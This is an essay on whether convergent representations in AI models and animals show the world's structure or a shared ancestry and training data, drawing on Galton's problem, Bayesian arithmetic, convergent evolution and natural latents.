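# Shared ancestry and shared training data as confounds in arguments from representational convergence

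## The argument from convergence and why it needs independent cases

Representational convergence occurs when separately formed systems come to represent the same inputs as similar and the same inputs as different. The systems may be brains or artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which learn from large collections of examples instead of following hand-written rules. A representation is the internal pattern of activity that an input produces, such as the firing of neurons in a monkey that sees a face, or a long list of numbers in a language model that processes the word "dog".

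Convergence is interesting because it looks like evidence about the world. If systems with little else in common all group dogs with wolves and apart from jellyfish, the division may well exist in nature, independent of the particular mind that draws it. Philosophers of science have a related view, convergent realism, that the sciences are converging on truth. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites this view as related to its own proposal that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

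Systems may converge because each has picked up the same structure in the world, which is a world-driven explanation. They may instead converge because they share an origin, such as common ancestors, inherited brain circuits, network architecture, training data or design choices, which is a provenance-driven explanation. They may also converge because they have similar senses and needs.

### The argument in steps

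1. Several systems sort the same inputs into the same groups.
2. So many other groupings were possible that coincidence is unlikely.
3. So the grouping reflects the structure of the world.

The second step, which rules out chance, is usually safe. There are 52 ways to divide five items into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten, so two systems that grouped items at random would rarely match. But ruling out chance shows only that something the systems have in common produced the match. That could be the world, a shared ancestor or a shared training set.

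The third step therefore assumes independence, meaning that the systems reached a similar result without a shared origin that would have produced it anyway. A shared origin weakens the inference only to the extent that it could have produced the particular agreement. For example, two mammals share an ancestor with hair, but the hair presumably has no bearing on how either of them sorts colours.

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes how this applies to AI models. When several models learn from the same data and the stronger ones agree more, they may only have become better at learning that dataset's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is more compelling evidence, and agreement between models trained on different types of data, such as pictures and text, is stronger still.

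### Comparing two similarity structures

The first step requires a way to tell whether two systems sort things alike. The numbers inside one network have no fixed correspondence to those inside another, so researchers pass the same items through both systems, measure how close each item is to every other within each system, and compare the two sets of closeness values. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

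Huh and colleagues write a representation as a function f that turns each input x into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. They measure the closeness of two inputs by the inner product ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The table of these values for all pairs of inputs is the system's kernel. If one system takes pictures and the other text, the experimenter gives picture i to the first and its caption to the second, then compares the two tables as before.

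The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the top of each item's list. Let Aᵢ be the k items closest to item i in system A, and Bᵢ the k items closest to it in system B. For n items the score is

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| counts the neighbours that appear in both sets. A score of 1 means that the two systems give every item the same neighbours, and 0 means that they never share one.

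Two imaginary systems each place five animals along a line. System A arranges them by kinship, with dog at 0, wolf at 1, fox at 3, cat at 7 and jellyfish at 19. System B arranges them roughly by how closely they are associated with the household, with cat at 0, dog at 2, wolf at 3, fox at 5 and jellyfish at 20. With k = 2 and closeness measured by distance along the line, each animal's nearest neighbours are as follows.

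| Animal | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, fox | wolf, cat | 1/2 |
| wolf | dog, fox | dog, fox | 2/2 |
| fox | wolf, dog | wolf, dog | 2/2 |
| cat | fox, wolf | dog, wolf | 1/2 |
| jellyfish | cat, fox | fox, wolf | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 3.5, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.7. Two systems that picked neighbours at random would share k/(n − 1) of them on average, which here is 2/4, or 0.5, so the score is only 0.2 above chance. The chance level falls as the number of items grows. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 on 1,024 captioned pictures, which gives a chance level of about 0.01, and their image and text models scored 0.16. Comparing these two numbers slightly overstates the models' alignment, because the 0.01 applies to one fixed pair of layers and Huh and colleagues took the best match over many pairs. They leave open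 whether 0.16 is strong alignment.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. Huh and colleagues take it from a 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues. Let K and L be the two systems' kernels. To centre each table, subtract from every entry its row average and its column average, then add back the overall average. With K′ and L′ for the centred tables,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ²)

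The result ranges from 0 to 1. For items on a line, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.77 for the five animals.

Without the jellyfish, CKA falls to 0.24, because most of the agreement came from both systems placing the jellyfish far from everything else. The nearest-neighbour score rises only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.75, though its chance level rises to 0.67. So the choice of items can determine whether we find convergence, and it affects the two measures differently.

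Huh and colleagues preferred the neighbour score because the exact similarity of unrelated things (their example is an orange and Bill Gates) may not matter. They report that CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment in their early attempts, and that the trend became clearer as they narrowed the comparison to fewer neighbours. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* that both sides of the current dispute over the hypothesis measure the wrong thing. They compare the direction from one item to another instead of the distance, and find more agreement.

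All of these measures describe how far two systems agree, but not why. The score of 0.7 would be the same whether each system had learned about animals from nature or both had started from the same animal encyclopaedia.

### Galton's objection

Anthropologists ran into this difficulty long before anyone compared neural networks. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, a study of marriage and descent, to the Anthropological Institute, whose journal printed it the following year. Tylor tabulated the customs of about 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", his term for customs that occur together.

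One of the customs was teknonymy, the practice of naming a parent after a child, as in "father of Mary". Tylor found it among thirty-odd peoples. In 22 of them the husband lived with his wife's family, and Tylor calculated that chance might have produced 11 such cases. In 14 the husband ceremonially avoided his wife's relatives, where he calculated that chance might have produced four. Tylor's table roughly confirms the second estimate. It lists this avoidance among 53 of 350 peoples, so one would expect four or five cases among thirty unconnected peoples. Tylor proposed to infer "causes acting over the whole range of mankind" from recurrences like these.

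This is the argument from convergence with peoples in place of brains or models. Francis Galton, the statistician, was present and objected that peoples may resemble each other because one borrowed from another or because both descend from a common source. Unless Tylor allowed for that, his table could not support conclusions about how institutions develop. The journal published Galton's remarks in the same volume, as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, paraphrase him as saying that cultural traits derived from a common source are duplicate copies of the original, not independent outcomes of a cause. If Tylor's 14 coincidences had fallen within four families of related peoples, and each family had inherited both customs together, he would have had only four independent cases, and far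 fewer than 350 units from which to estimate the effect of chance.

Tylor's defenders could reply that certain intricate customs occur in a few tribes too scattered to have a common historical origin. The anthropologist Franz Boas sets out this view in a passage reproduced in AnthroBase's *Boas on the Limitations of the Comparative Method*. They would be right to argue for independence instead of assuming it, but distance does not reliably show independence. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) points out that Tonga and Tuvalu share customs from a common Polynesian population even though they lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart.

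Researchers now call this difficulty Galton's problem, and it can be severe. Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal link but neighbouring or culturally related nations resembled each other. An ordinary regression should report a spurious link about 5% of the time. It did so in up to 77% of runs when geography strongly influenced both variables, and in 36% when shared ancestry did. They then reanalysed twelve correlations from earlier research, controlling for proximity and ancestry, and found that half were compatible with no association. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example that countries with more Nobel prizes have more IKEA stores, largely because northern Europe has plenty of both and contributes several countries to the sample.

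Bromham and colleagues argue that ignoring relatedness is a drastic assumption, even when nobody knows the true family tree. An analysis without any correction treats the Netherlands as no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. Similarly, a researcher who counts ten AI models as ten independent cases because little is known about their training data has assumed that shared data did not influence the result.

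### What copies are worth

Odds make it easiest to see how dependence between cases weakens the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a system has a certain category with probability 0.8 if the category reflects the world, and 0.2 if it does not. Finding one system with the category then multiplies the odds that the category reflects the world by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

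Five independent systems multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024. If the other four are copies of the first, they are certain to have the category once the first has it, on either hypothesis, so each contributes a factor of 1 and the total stays at 4. A sceptic who began at 20 to 1 against should end at about 51 to 1 in favour after seeing five independent systems, but at 5 to 1 against after seeing one system and four copies.

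Real cases fall somewhere in between. Statisticians have a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as n related ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two cases. For five systems with r = 0.8, the effective number of independent cases is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 when r = 0.8.

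This is only a rough guide to odds. The formula concerns the precision of an average, and the odds depend on how the systems came to resemble each other. Raising 4 to the power of 1.19, the unrounded effective number, gives a multiplier of 5.2. Compare two ways in which five systems could have a correlation of 0.8:

- There is an 80% chance that all five copied one original, and a 20% chance that all five arose separately. If all five have the category, the multiplier is 4.4.
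- Each system separately has an 89% chance of having kept the answer of a common ancestor, and otherwise found its own. The multiplier is 5.6.

Those figures are close to each other and far from 1,024. The formula is a worse guide when dependence is weaker. At r = 0.2 it gives a multiplier of about 47, while all-or-nothing copying gives 10.5 and piecemeal copying gives 41.5.

The value of r has to measure only the resemblance that a shared origin would produce whether or not the category reflects the world. A CKA score of 0.8 between two models cannot be used as r, because the score also includes any agreement that the world produced, and discounting that agreement would discard the evidence in question. An estimate of r has to come from known provenance, such as a family tree or a record of who trained which model on which data.

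### How the world reaches the systems

Similar representations can both reflect the world and come from a shared origin, because the world can shape the systems through that origin. The arithmetic so far has treated these two explanations as rivals. The world shaped the ancestors of living animals through natural selection, and those ancestors passed on genes and circuits to the animals whose brains researchers now compare. The world also shaped the people who produced the books, photographs and captions that AI models were trained on.

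A second route goes directly from the world to each system. A lineage continues to evolve after it splits from its relatives, and an animal learns from its own experience. Many AI models have little such direct contact with the world. Even a photograph, which is closer to the scene than a sentence about it, depends on someone's choice of where to point the camera. Huh and colleagues present their hypothesis with a diagram of one underlying reality and two projections of it, images and text. The diagram allows for text derived from the images or from some other measurement, and the human author belongs between that measurement and the text.

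AI models have a large common source in their training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the internet, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also share Wikipedia and collections of books. Design choices are another common source. Huh and colleagues concede that AI researchers often aim, openly or not, to build systems that reason like people, and that this could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

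A source of this kind can be informative. If five newspapers reprint one agency report, the reader has one report, but it may be a very good one if the reporter witnessed the events. The factor of 4 for a single case was an assumption for the example. A category that proved useful to an ancestral species over millions of years, or one that thousands of writers settled on after looking at actual dogs, might deserve a much larger factor, and its copies would together deserve that same factor. It is hard to say how much larger, because Galton's objection also applies to the source. The writers were not fully independent, since they had the same kind of eyes and many of them had read each other.

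A shared source can also produce the same agreement that the world would. Descendants inherit an accident of ancestry or a habit of caption-writing in the same form as a discovery, so an observer who sees only the descendants cannot tell which it was. Their agreement might be more informative if they could have lost what they inherited. If lineages tend to lose categories that don't help them, a category's survival in several lineages is stronger evidence that it reflects the world than mere copying would be, though weaker evidence than independent origins. Strictly, survival is evidence that the category was useful, and a useful category may still be crude.

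Independent origins would not settle the matter either, because two systems with no common source can still have the same Umwelt, a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism (or, by extension, a model) can sense, use and act on. They would miss the same things and have reason to draw the same distinctions. A category that both arrived at might therefore reflect only the part of the world that systems of that kind encounter.

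## The case that the world's structure explains convergence

### Inherited similarity and successful prediction

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that the world has shaped animals' categories, an argument that does not depend on comparing species. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) asks what makes an observation support a general rule. He connects the answer with our "innate flair" for natural kinds, groups that exist in nature whether or not anyone classifies them.

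The encyclopaedia entry *Natural kind* quotes his example. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. It must already have some standard of similarity, because otherwise every new stimulus would be equally like the old one and the animal could never form a habit.

Quine presumed that natural selection produced this standard, insofar as it fits regularities in nature and so makes simple predictions reasonably successful (quoted in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). He adds that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind" (quoted on Quotewise). According to OECS, an encyclopaedia of cognitive science, realists about natural kinds hold that categories such as "water" and "dog" are more useful than "round and green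 things" because they track actual similarities in the world.

Galton's objection does not affect this argument, because the evidence is successful prediction, which a single lineage could supply. For the same reason, agreement between species adds little support, especially if they inherited one standard of similarity from a common ancestor. The blog Evolving Thoughts objects that we inherit only dispositions to form such standards. If so, each animal's own experience also shapes its standards, and agreement between species is somewhat stronger evidence.

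The argument also supports less than a realist might want, because a useful category may still be crude. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing will eat well wherever most such things are flies, though "small dark moving thing" is hardly a natural kind. Quine saw the inherited categories as a starting point that science goes on to replace. He described science as developing away from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards a more objective one, on which things are alike to the degree that they are interchangeable parts of the "cosmic machine".

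### Repeated evolution as repeated experiment

Other defenders rely on counting cases. In convergent evolution, lineages separately evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Porpoises, for example, evolved their fins separately and did not inherit them from fish. McGhee, in *Convergent Evolution* (2011), argues that lineages keep taking the same evolutionary pathways because only a limited number are available.

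Biologists have only one history of life to observe, and they cannot rerun it to see which outcomes recur. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, describe how defenders of convergence treat separate lineages that evolved similar solutions to similar problems as reruns within that history. They use this argument against the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that replaying the history of life would produce a radically different outcome.

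The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes the argument furthest. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls evolution "remarkably predictable" and gives cases at many scales:

- Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved similar forms for burrowing and for living in trees, among rocks and in torrents, and their tadpoles match too. Madagascar's poisonous mantellid frogs have no Asian counterpart, but they closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics.
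- Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds.
- Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming.

He also discusses a case that seems to count against him. Richard Lenski and colleagues let 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve, and after more than 30,000 generations one acquired the ability to feed on citrate, apparently through chance mutations. Conway Morris accepts the luck but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microorganisms can already use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can do so with the help of plasmids, small separate pieces of DNA.

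How much these cases prove depends on what the lineages had in common before they converged. The frogs already shared a frog's skin and a frog's way of developing from an egg. Lenski's populations began as copies, so parallel changes among them show what *E. coli* tends to do in a flask. Conway Morris recognizes this difficulty in the case of flight. Walking on two legs and having modified skin coverings prepared theropods to fly, so he asks how probable theropods were. In answer, he cites *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile outside the dinosaurs that separately evolved a theropod-like body. But *Effigia* was still a reptile, so one can also ask how probable reptiles were.

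Powell and Mariscal therefore criticize defenders for treating all convergences as equally informative. Repetition within a group may show only that its members inherited the same ways of developing, which is compatible with Gould's view. Convergences between distantly related groups are better evidence. McGhee, in *Convergent Evolution on Earth* (2019), notes that many sea animals resemble land plants, which evolved similar forms much later. An inherited body plan seems unlikely to explain that resemblance, and the swimming motors of bacteria and archaea are impressive for the same reason.

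Conway Morris extends the conclusion to other planets. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he* reports his view that an Earth-like world should evolve shark-like predators, mangroves and mushrooms. For the question of shared categories, though, the step from bodies to minds is more doubtful. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, extinct marine reptiles, both evolved flippers, and the shared shape is evidence about water and how animals swim through it. If two unrelated animals both came to distinguish the edible from the poisonous, their agreement would likewise be evidence about the world and the need to eat. Conway Morris holds that convergence extends to cognitive processes, but examples of convergent bodies cannot establish that.

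### Three pressures on AI models

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why AI models should come to represent things in similar ways. First, models learn many tasks, and each added task reduces the number of representations that serve all of them well. Second, if a best representation exists for a given training objective, a larger model is more likely to contain something close to it. Third, deep networks tend to settle on simple fits to their data, even though a very large model could fit the same data in countless complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with model size.

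"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers some evidence that the world's structure explains convergence. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks also represented 1,000 pictures of places more similarly to one another. But shared training data could also explain this result if the stronger models had more of it in common.

Each of the three pressures pushes models towards the best solution for their training, which need not be an accurate picture of the world. Huh and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a model that fits more data will also fit reality better. That holds only if the data are a fair sample of reality, not just of what people post online. Huh and colleagues accept such a condition when they predict that larger models will make fewer false statements, provided the training data are a "sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements".

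The preference for simplicity is also a shared origin. If all deep networks favour simple fits because of how people design and train them, they may converge on the same oversimplification. Huh and colleagues therefore need the further premise that the world is simple too, which they support by appealing to scientists who think the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But simple fundamental laws give little support to the claim that the difference between a dog and a fox is simple.

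Simplicity does not guarantee a single answer either. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies transducers, idealised machines whose hidden states determine how they respond to actions. Some simple patterns of response have several implementations so different in structure that no map can match their states even approximately. If the machines are linear, with vectors as states and a linear operation at each step, the smallest ones that give the same responses do match, and they still match roughly when their responses differ slightly. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour linear transducers but knows of no experiment that has found them there. Even the linear result assumes that the machines already respond in nearly the same way, as models might after learning from similar data.

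### From co-occurrence to a shared geometry

Huh and colleagues also use a mathematical argument to propose one candidate for what models converge on. Their idealised world is a sequence of separate events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Each observer assigns every event its own fixed symbol, such as a picture or a word.

The learner in the argument is contrastive. It learns to distinguish pairs of events that occurred close together in time from pairs whose events were drawn separately at random from the whole record. Well-known examples include SimCLR for images and SimCSE for sentences.

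Suppose the only events on a street are the appearances of a dog, a cat or a car. Out of 100 genuine pairs, the counts are as follows.

| First event | then dog | then cat | then car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| cat | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| car | 4 | 4 | 72 | 80 |

Dogs make up 10% of events and so do cats. Random pairing would therefore produce "dog, then cat" in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or once in 100 pairs. Genuine pairs contain it twice. A learner that receives equal numbers of genuine and random pairs should give odds of 2 to 1 that a dog followed by a cat is genuine. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

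PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the share of genuine pairs that consist of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares of the separate events. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 1 means that two events occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and −1 means half as often. The values for the street are as follows.

| | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | −1 |
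| cat | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| car | −1 | −1 | 0.17 |

The learner does not store this table. It gives each event a vector f and uses the inner product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds. The best it can do is to make every inner product equal the PMI plus some constant c:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

With c = 1, the vectors (1.73, 0, 0) for dog, (1.15, 1.29, 0) for cat and (0, 0, 1.08) for car achieve this. The inner product of dog and cat is 1.73 × 1.15, or about 2, as required. Rotating all three vectors together would work equally well, so the learner's numbers can vary while the relations between the vectors stay fixed.

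Such vectors do not exist for every table. Huh and colleagues prove that they exist if the world is "sufficiently smooth", which requires each event to co-occur with itself much more often than with others, relative to chance. They call the condition somewhat strict and think convergence can probably occur without it.

Now suppose one learner has a photograph of each event and another has a word for each. If every dog is recorded with the same photograph and the same word, the co-occurrence counts are the same in both datasets. Both learners therefore get the same PMI table and, up to a constant, the same inner products, though neither has seen the other's data. In this idealised world, they would score 1 on both the nearest-neighbour measure and CKA.

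### What the derivation assumes

The two learners agree because both have a complete record of the same events. Each way of observing is deterministic and bijective, meaning that an event always produces the same symbol and no two events share one. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates the hypothesis to make the common source explicit. It assumes that a separate function generates each kind of observation from one underlying space, so learning amounts to running these functions backwards.

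Real observations are seldom one-to-one. If the diarist writes "pet" for both dogs and cats, the diary no longer distinguishes them. "Pet, then pet" makes up 12 of every 100 genuine pairs, compared with four expected by chance, so its PMI is 1.58. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only the one-to-one case. They suggest that in other cases, models can agree only to the extent that the two kinds of observation share information.

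The common record creates a more serious problem for inferring the world's structure from convergence. Suppose that dogs and cats on the street follow one another no more often than chance, but a photographer likes to put them side by side in an album. The counts above could then describe the album. If one model learns from the pictures and another from a diarist's captions to them, both learn a PMI of 1 between dog and cat. The proof still holds, but their agreement reflects the photographer's preference rather than how dogs and cats appear on the street.

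The derivation gives the two learners a common source and shows that certain learners will recover the same statistics from it. So it does not treat them as independent in the sense that the argument from convergence needs. Other evidence has to establish whether that source is the world itself or a shared dataset.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pixel colours occur near each other in a standard set of small photographs, and used the PMI values to make a map of colours. This map resembled both the one they obtained from language models and a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. This is a good sign that co-occurrence carries information about colour. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and the chart records human perception, so the result does not show whether the resemblance comes from the structure of light or of human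 eyes.

Real models also appear to agree less than the derivation implies. In its idealised world, models would agree completely on both each item's near neighbours and the overall arrangement of items. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined the evidence after correcting for a tendency of larger models to inflate similarity scores. According to the EPFL project page, agreement on near neighbours survived the correction, but agreement on the overall arrangement mostly disappeared.

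### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask a related question without assuming any particular kind of learner. Two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent never observes directly. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers.

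The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. The result requires three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows the value of its own latent, X₁ tells it nothing further about X₂. This must hold for both agents.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

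A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. For example, suppose someone draws a coin from a bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins and tosses it twice, with X₁ and X₂ as the results. Alice's latent is the type of coin. She can learn it from either toss, and once she knows it she can predict the second toss with certainty. Bob's latent might be the type of coin together with the year on it. His latent determines hers, but not the reverse.

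Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it must capture everything the two tosses have in common. Alice can recover her latent from either toss, so it is something they have in common. Bob's latent must therefore contain Alice's.

Conversely, given the first two conditions, only a natural latent comes with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially screens itself off from X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is what redundancy requires.

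Exact cases are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell show that the results still hold approximately when there are small errors. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often (the median result), and then repeats the process. The two batches give the same result unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first result is only 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. Temperature is a more familiar natural latent. Any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium reveals it, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common.

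Natural latents do not always exist. If each part contains only one toss of an ordinary biased coin, the bias satisfies mediation, but no single toss reveals it. When natural latents do exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use them. A natural latent is the least that an agent must remember to predict one part of the world from another, so systems with limited capacity should tend to use it. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

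The first condition matters most for the argument from convergence, because the theorem assumes that the agents agree about the distribution of observations. Alice and Bob may have reached that agreement by studying the world separately, by reading the same books or by copying each other. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two halves of an encyclopaedia, and a reader can identify its house style from either half. The theorem then guarantees that any agent whose latents fully explain what the halves have in common has latents that determine the house style, and this guarantee is as strong as the one for agreement about temperature.

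Wentworth and Lorell's evidence that convergence happens in practice has the same limitation. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain concepts people can interpret, and that networks resemble one another. But babies and their parents have common ancestors, and the networks learned largely from human data, so we would also expect all of this if the convergence came from shared provenance. The theorem is more useful where we have separate reason to think the observations come from the world, as we do with a gas and a thermometer.

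### The relational reading

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics of Huh and colleagues, but rejects their conclusion about reality. The mathematics compares representations only through relations between items, and the end point of convergence is a statistic of which items occur together in the data. Any reality behind the data is therefore an assumption added to the mathematics. The paper's alternative reading draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this reading, categories are useful summaries whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, and human practice connects pictures with words. The geometry that models share then reflects that practice at one moment.

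*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. This seems mostly a matter of wording, since Huh and colleagues can say that models converge on a representation of certain statistics of the distribution, and their proof identifies which statistics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a harder problem, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, correlations alone are not enough to determine whether it is a representation of dogs that sometimes goes wrong or a correct representation of "dog or fox at dusk". They are also not enough to determine whether a model represents dogs or dogs as people tend to photograph them.

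PMI also differs from the likeness that interested Quine, because it measures co-occurrence. A dog and its lead are often together, so their PMI is high, but a dog and a wolf rarely are, so their PMI may be low even though zoologists put them in the same family. Models may well learn this kind of likeness by other means, but the proof only covers co-occurrence.

Huh and colleagues can best reply that a relational description can still describe the world. A table of distances between towns is purely relational, yet a surveyor can draw an accurate map from it. Rain and umbrellas occur together in the data partly because rain makes people wet, so a statistic that records the pairing has captured something true. *Reality and Practice* concedes much of this when it describes practice as operating "under physical constraint". Huh and colleagues concede in turn that an event may be only a label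 linking observations, and that the pattern of these labels may itself be the "platonic reality".

The reply correctly shows that a co-occurrence statistic can describe the world, but one compiled from the photographer's album would have the same form and mainly describe the photographer's choices. The two readings lead to different expectations about what would happen if photographers stopped pairing cats with dogs while the animals behaved as before. The geometry in models trained on the new pictures should shift if it depends on photographers' practice, but stay much the same if it comes from the animals' behaviour.

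## The case that a shared origin explains convergence

### Gould's account of repeated evolution

Stephen Jay Gould accepted that evolution often repeats itself, but he explained the repetition differently from Conway Morris. Gould argued that each lineage inherits a way of building a body from an embryo, which makes some changes easy and others almost impossible. Related lineages that face similar problems tend to reach similar solutions because the same few solutions are easy for all of them to evolve.

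Powell and Mariscal give one of Gould's examples. Several groups of crustaceans have separately turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs called maxillipeds. Each time, natural selection worked on the same inherited system for developing limbs. Had the early history of animals gone differently, that system might never have existed, and without it maxillipeds would not have evolved.

How predictable evolution looks depends on how far back one starts. If evolution were rerun from a fairly recent point in crustacean history, maxillipeds might evolve again and again, but if it were rerun from the Cambrian period, when most of the major animal body plans arose, there might be no crustaceans at all. Gould thought that luck largely decided which of the early animals survived.

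He accepted that physics imposes some general forms on living things. Powell and Mariscal think he would have readily agreed that complex aquatic animals tend to evolve a streamlined shape. He considered such regularities too broad to determine the details that interest biologists, but Powell and Mariscal point out that he gave no argument for finding the broad regularities less interesting.

The level of detail also matters for shared categories. Two animals that both treat some things as food and other things as danger agree on very little, but if they also count the same forty plants as food, they agree on much more, and a common ancestor that ate those plants becomes a serious rival explanation.

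### Why the number of cases can mislead

Powell and Mariscal call repeated evolution "Gouldian repetition" when selection acts on inherited developmental mechanisms that could easily have been different, and "true convergence" otherwise. The usual definition of convergent evolution covers both, because it requires only that the common ancestor lacked the trait. The ancestor may still have passed on the mechanisms that produce it.

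Many cases of convergence may therefore be weaker evidence than a few. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times. Plants evolved vessels for carrying water far less often, yet Powell and Mariscal regard the vessels as better evidence of how life in general would evolve. The physics of moving water is the same everywhere, but ant mimicry requires ants, and all the mimics started with the jointed body they share with ants.

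The odds from the first section show how severe this problem can be. Keep the same probabilities, 0.8 if the world favours an outcome and 0.2 if not, but suppose there is also a 10% chance that inherited development gives every lineage the 0.8 probability whatever the world is like. If all n lineages have the outcome, the multiplier becomes

0.8ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ)

This can never exceed 10, however many lineages there are.

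| Chance that inherited development would produce the outcome anyway | 2 lineages | 5 lineages | 70 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 1,024 | about 10⁴² |
| 1% | 13.9 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.9 | 10 |

Two lineages with a 1% doubt about their independence are better evidence than seventy with a 10% doubt. Once a researcher has a handful of cases, reducing that doubt helps much more than finding more.

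### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal propose grading each repeated outcome on specificity, independence, and scope. An outcome is more specific when the cases resemble one another in more respects, so blubber is more specific than insulation. It is more independent when inherited developmental machinery contributed less to the resemblance. Its scope is how common the necessary conditions are, and the rarest one sets the limit. Outcomes that rate highly on all three are the best evidence against Gould.

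A claim about convergence can easily gain scope and independence by becoming less specific, without anyone noticing. McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. If he means only that they would be streamlined, the claim applies widely and has support from independent lineages, but Gould could accept it. If he means that they would resemble porpoises in other ways too, the evidence is much weaker, because such close resemblances occur only among vertebrates. Squid are also streamlined, but otherwise they have little in common with sharks except their eyes.

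The following table applies the three grades to some of Powell and Mariscal's cases.

| Repeated outcome | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined swimmers | low | high | wide |
| Red, trumpet-shaped flowers that attract hummingbirds | high | probably low | narrow |
| *Anolis* body types | high | low | narrow |
| Image-forming eyes | high | fairly high | wide |

### Anolis lizards

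The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean look like an ideal natural experiment. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* describes a group of about 140 species with six recurring body types. Each type lives in a different part of the vegetation, such as tree crowns, trunks, twigs or grass. Most of the types evolved separately on each of the four largest islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico.

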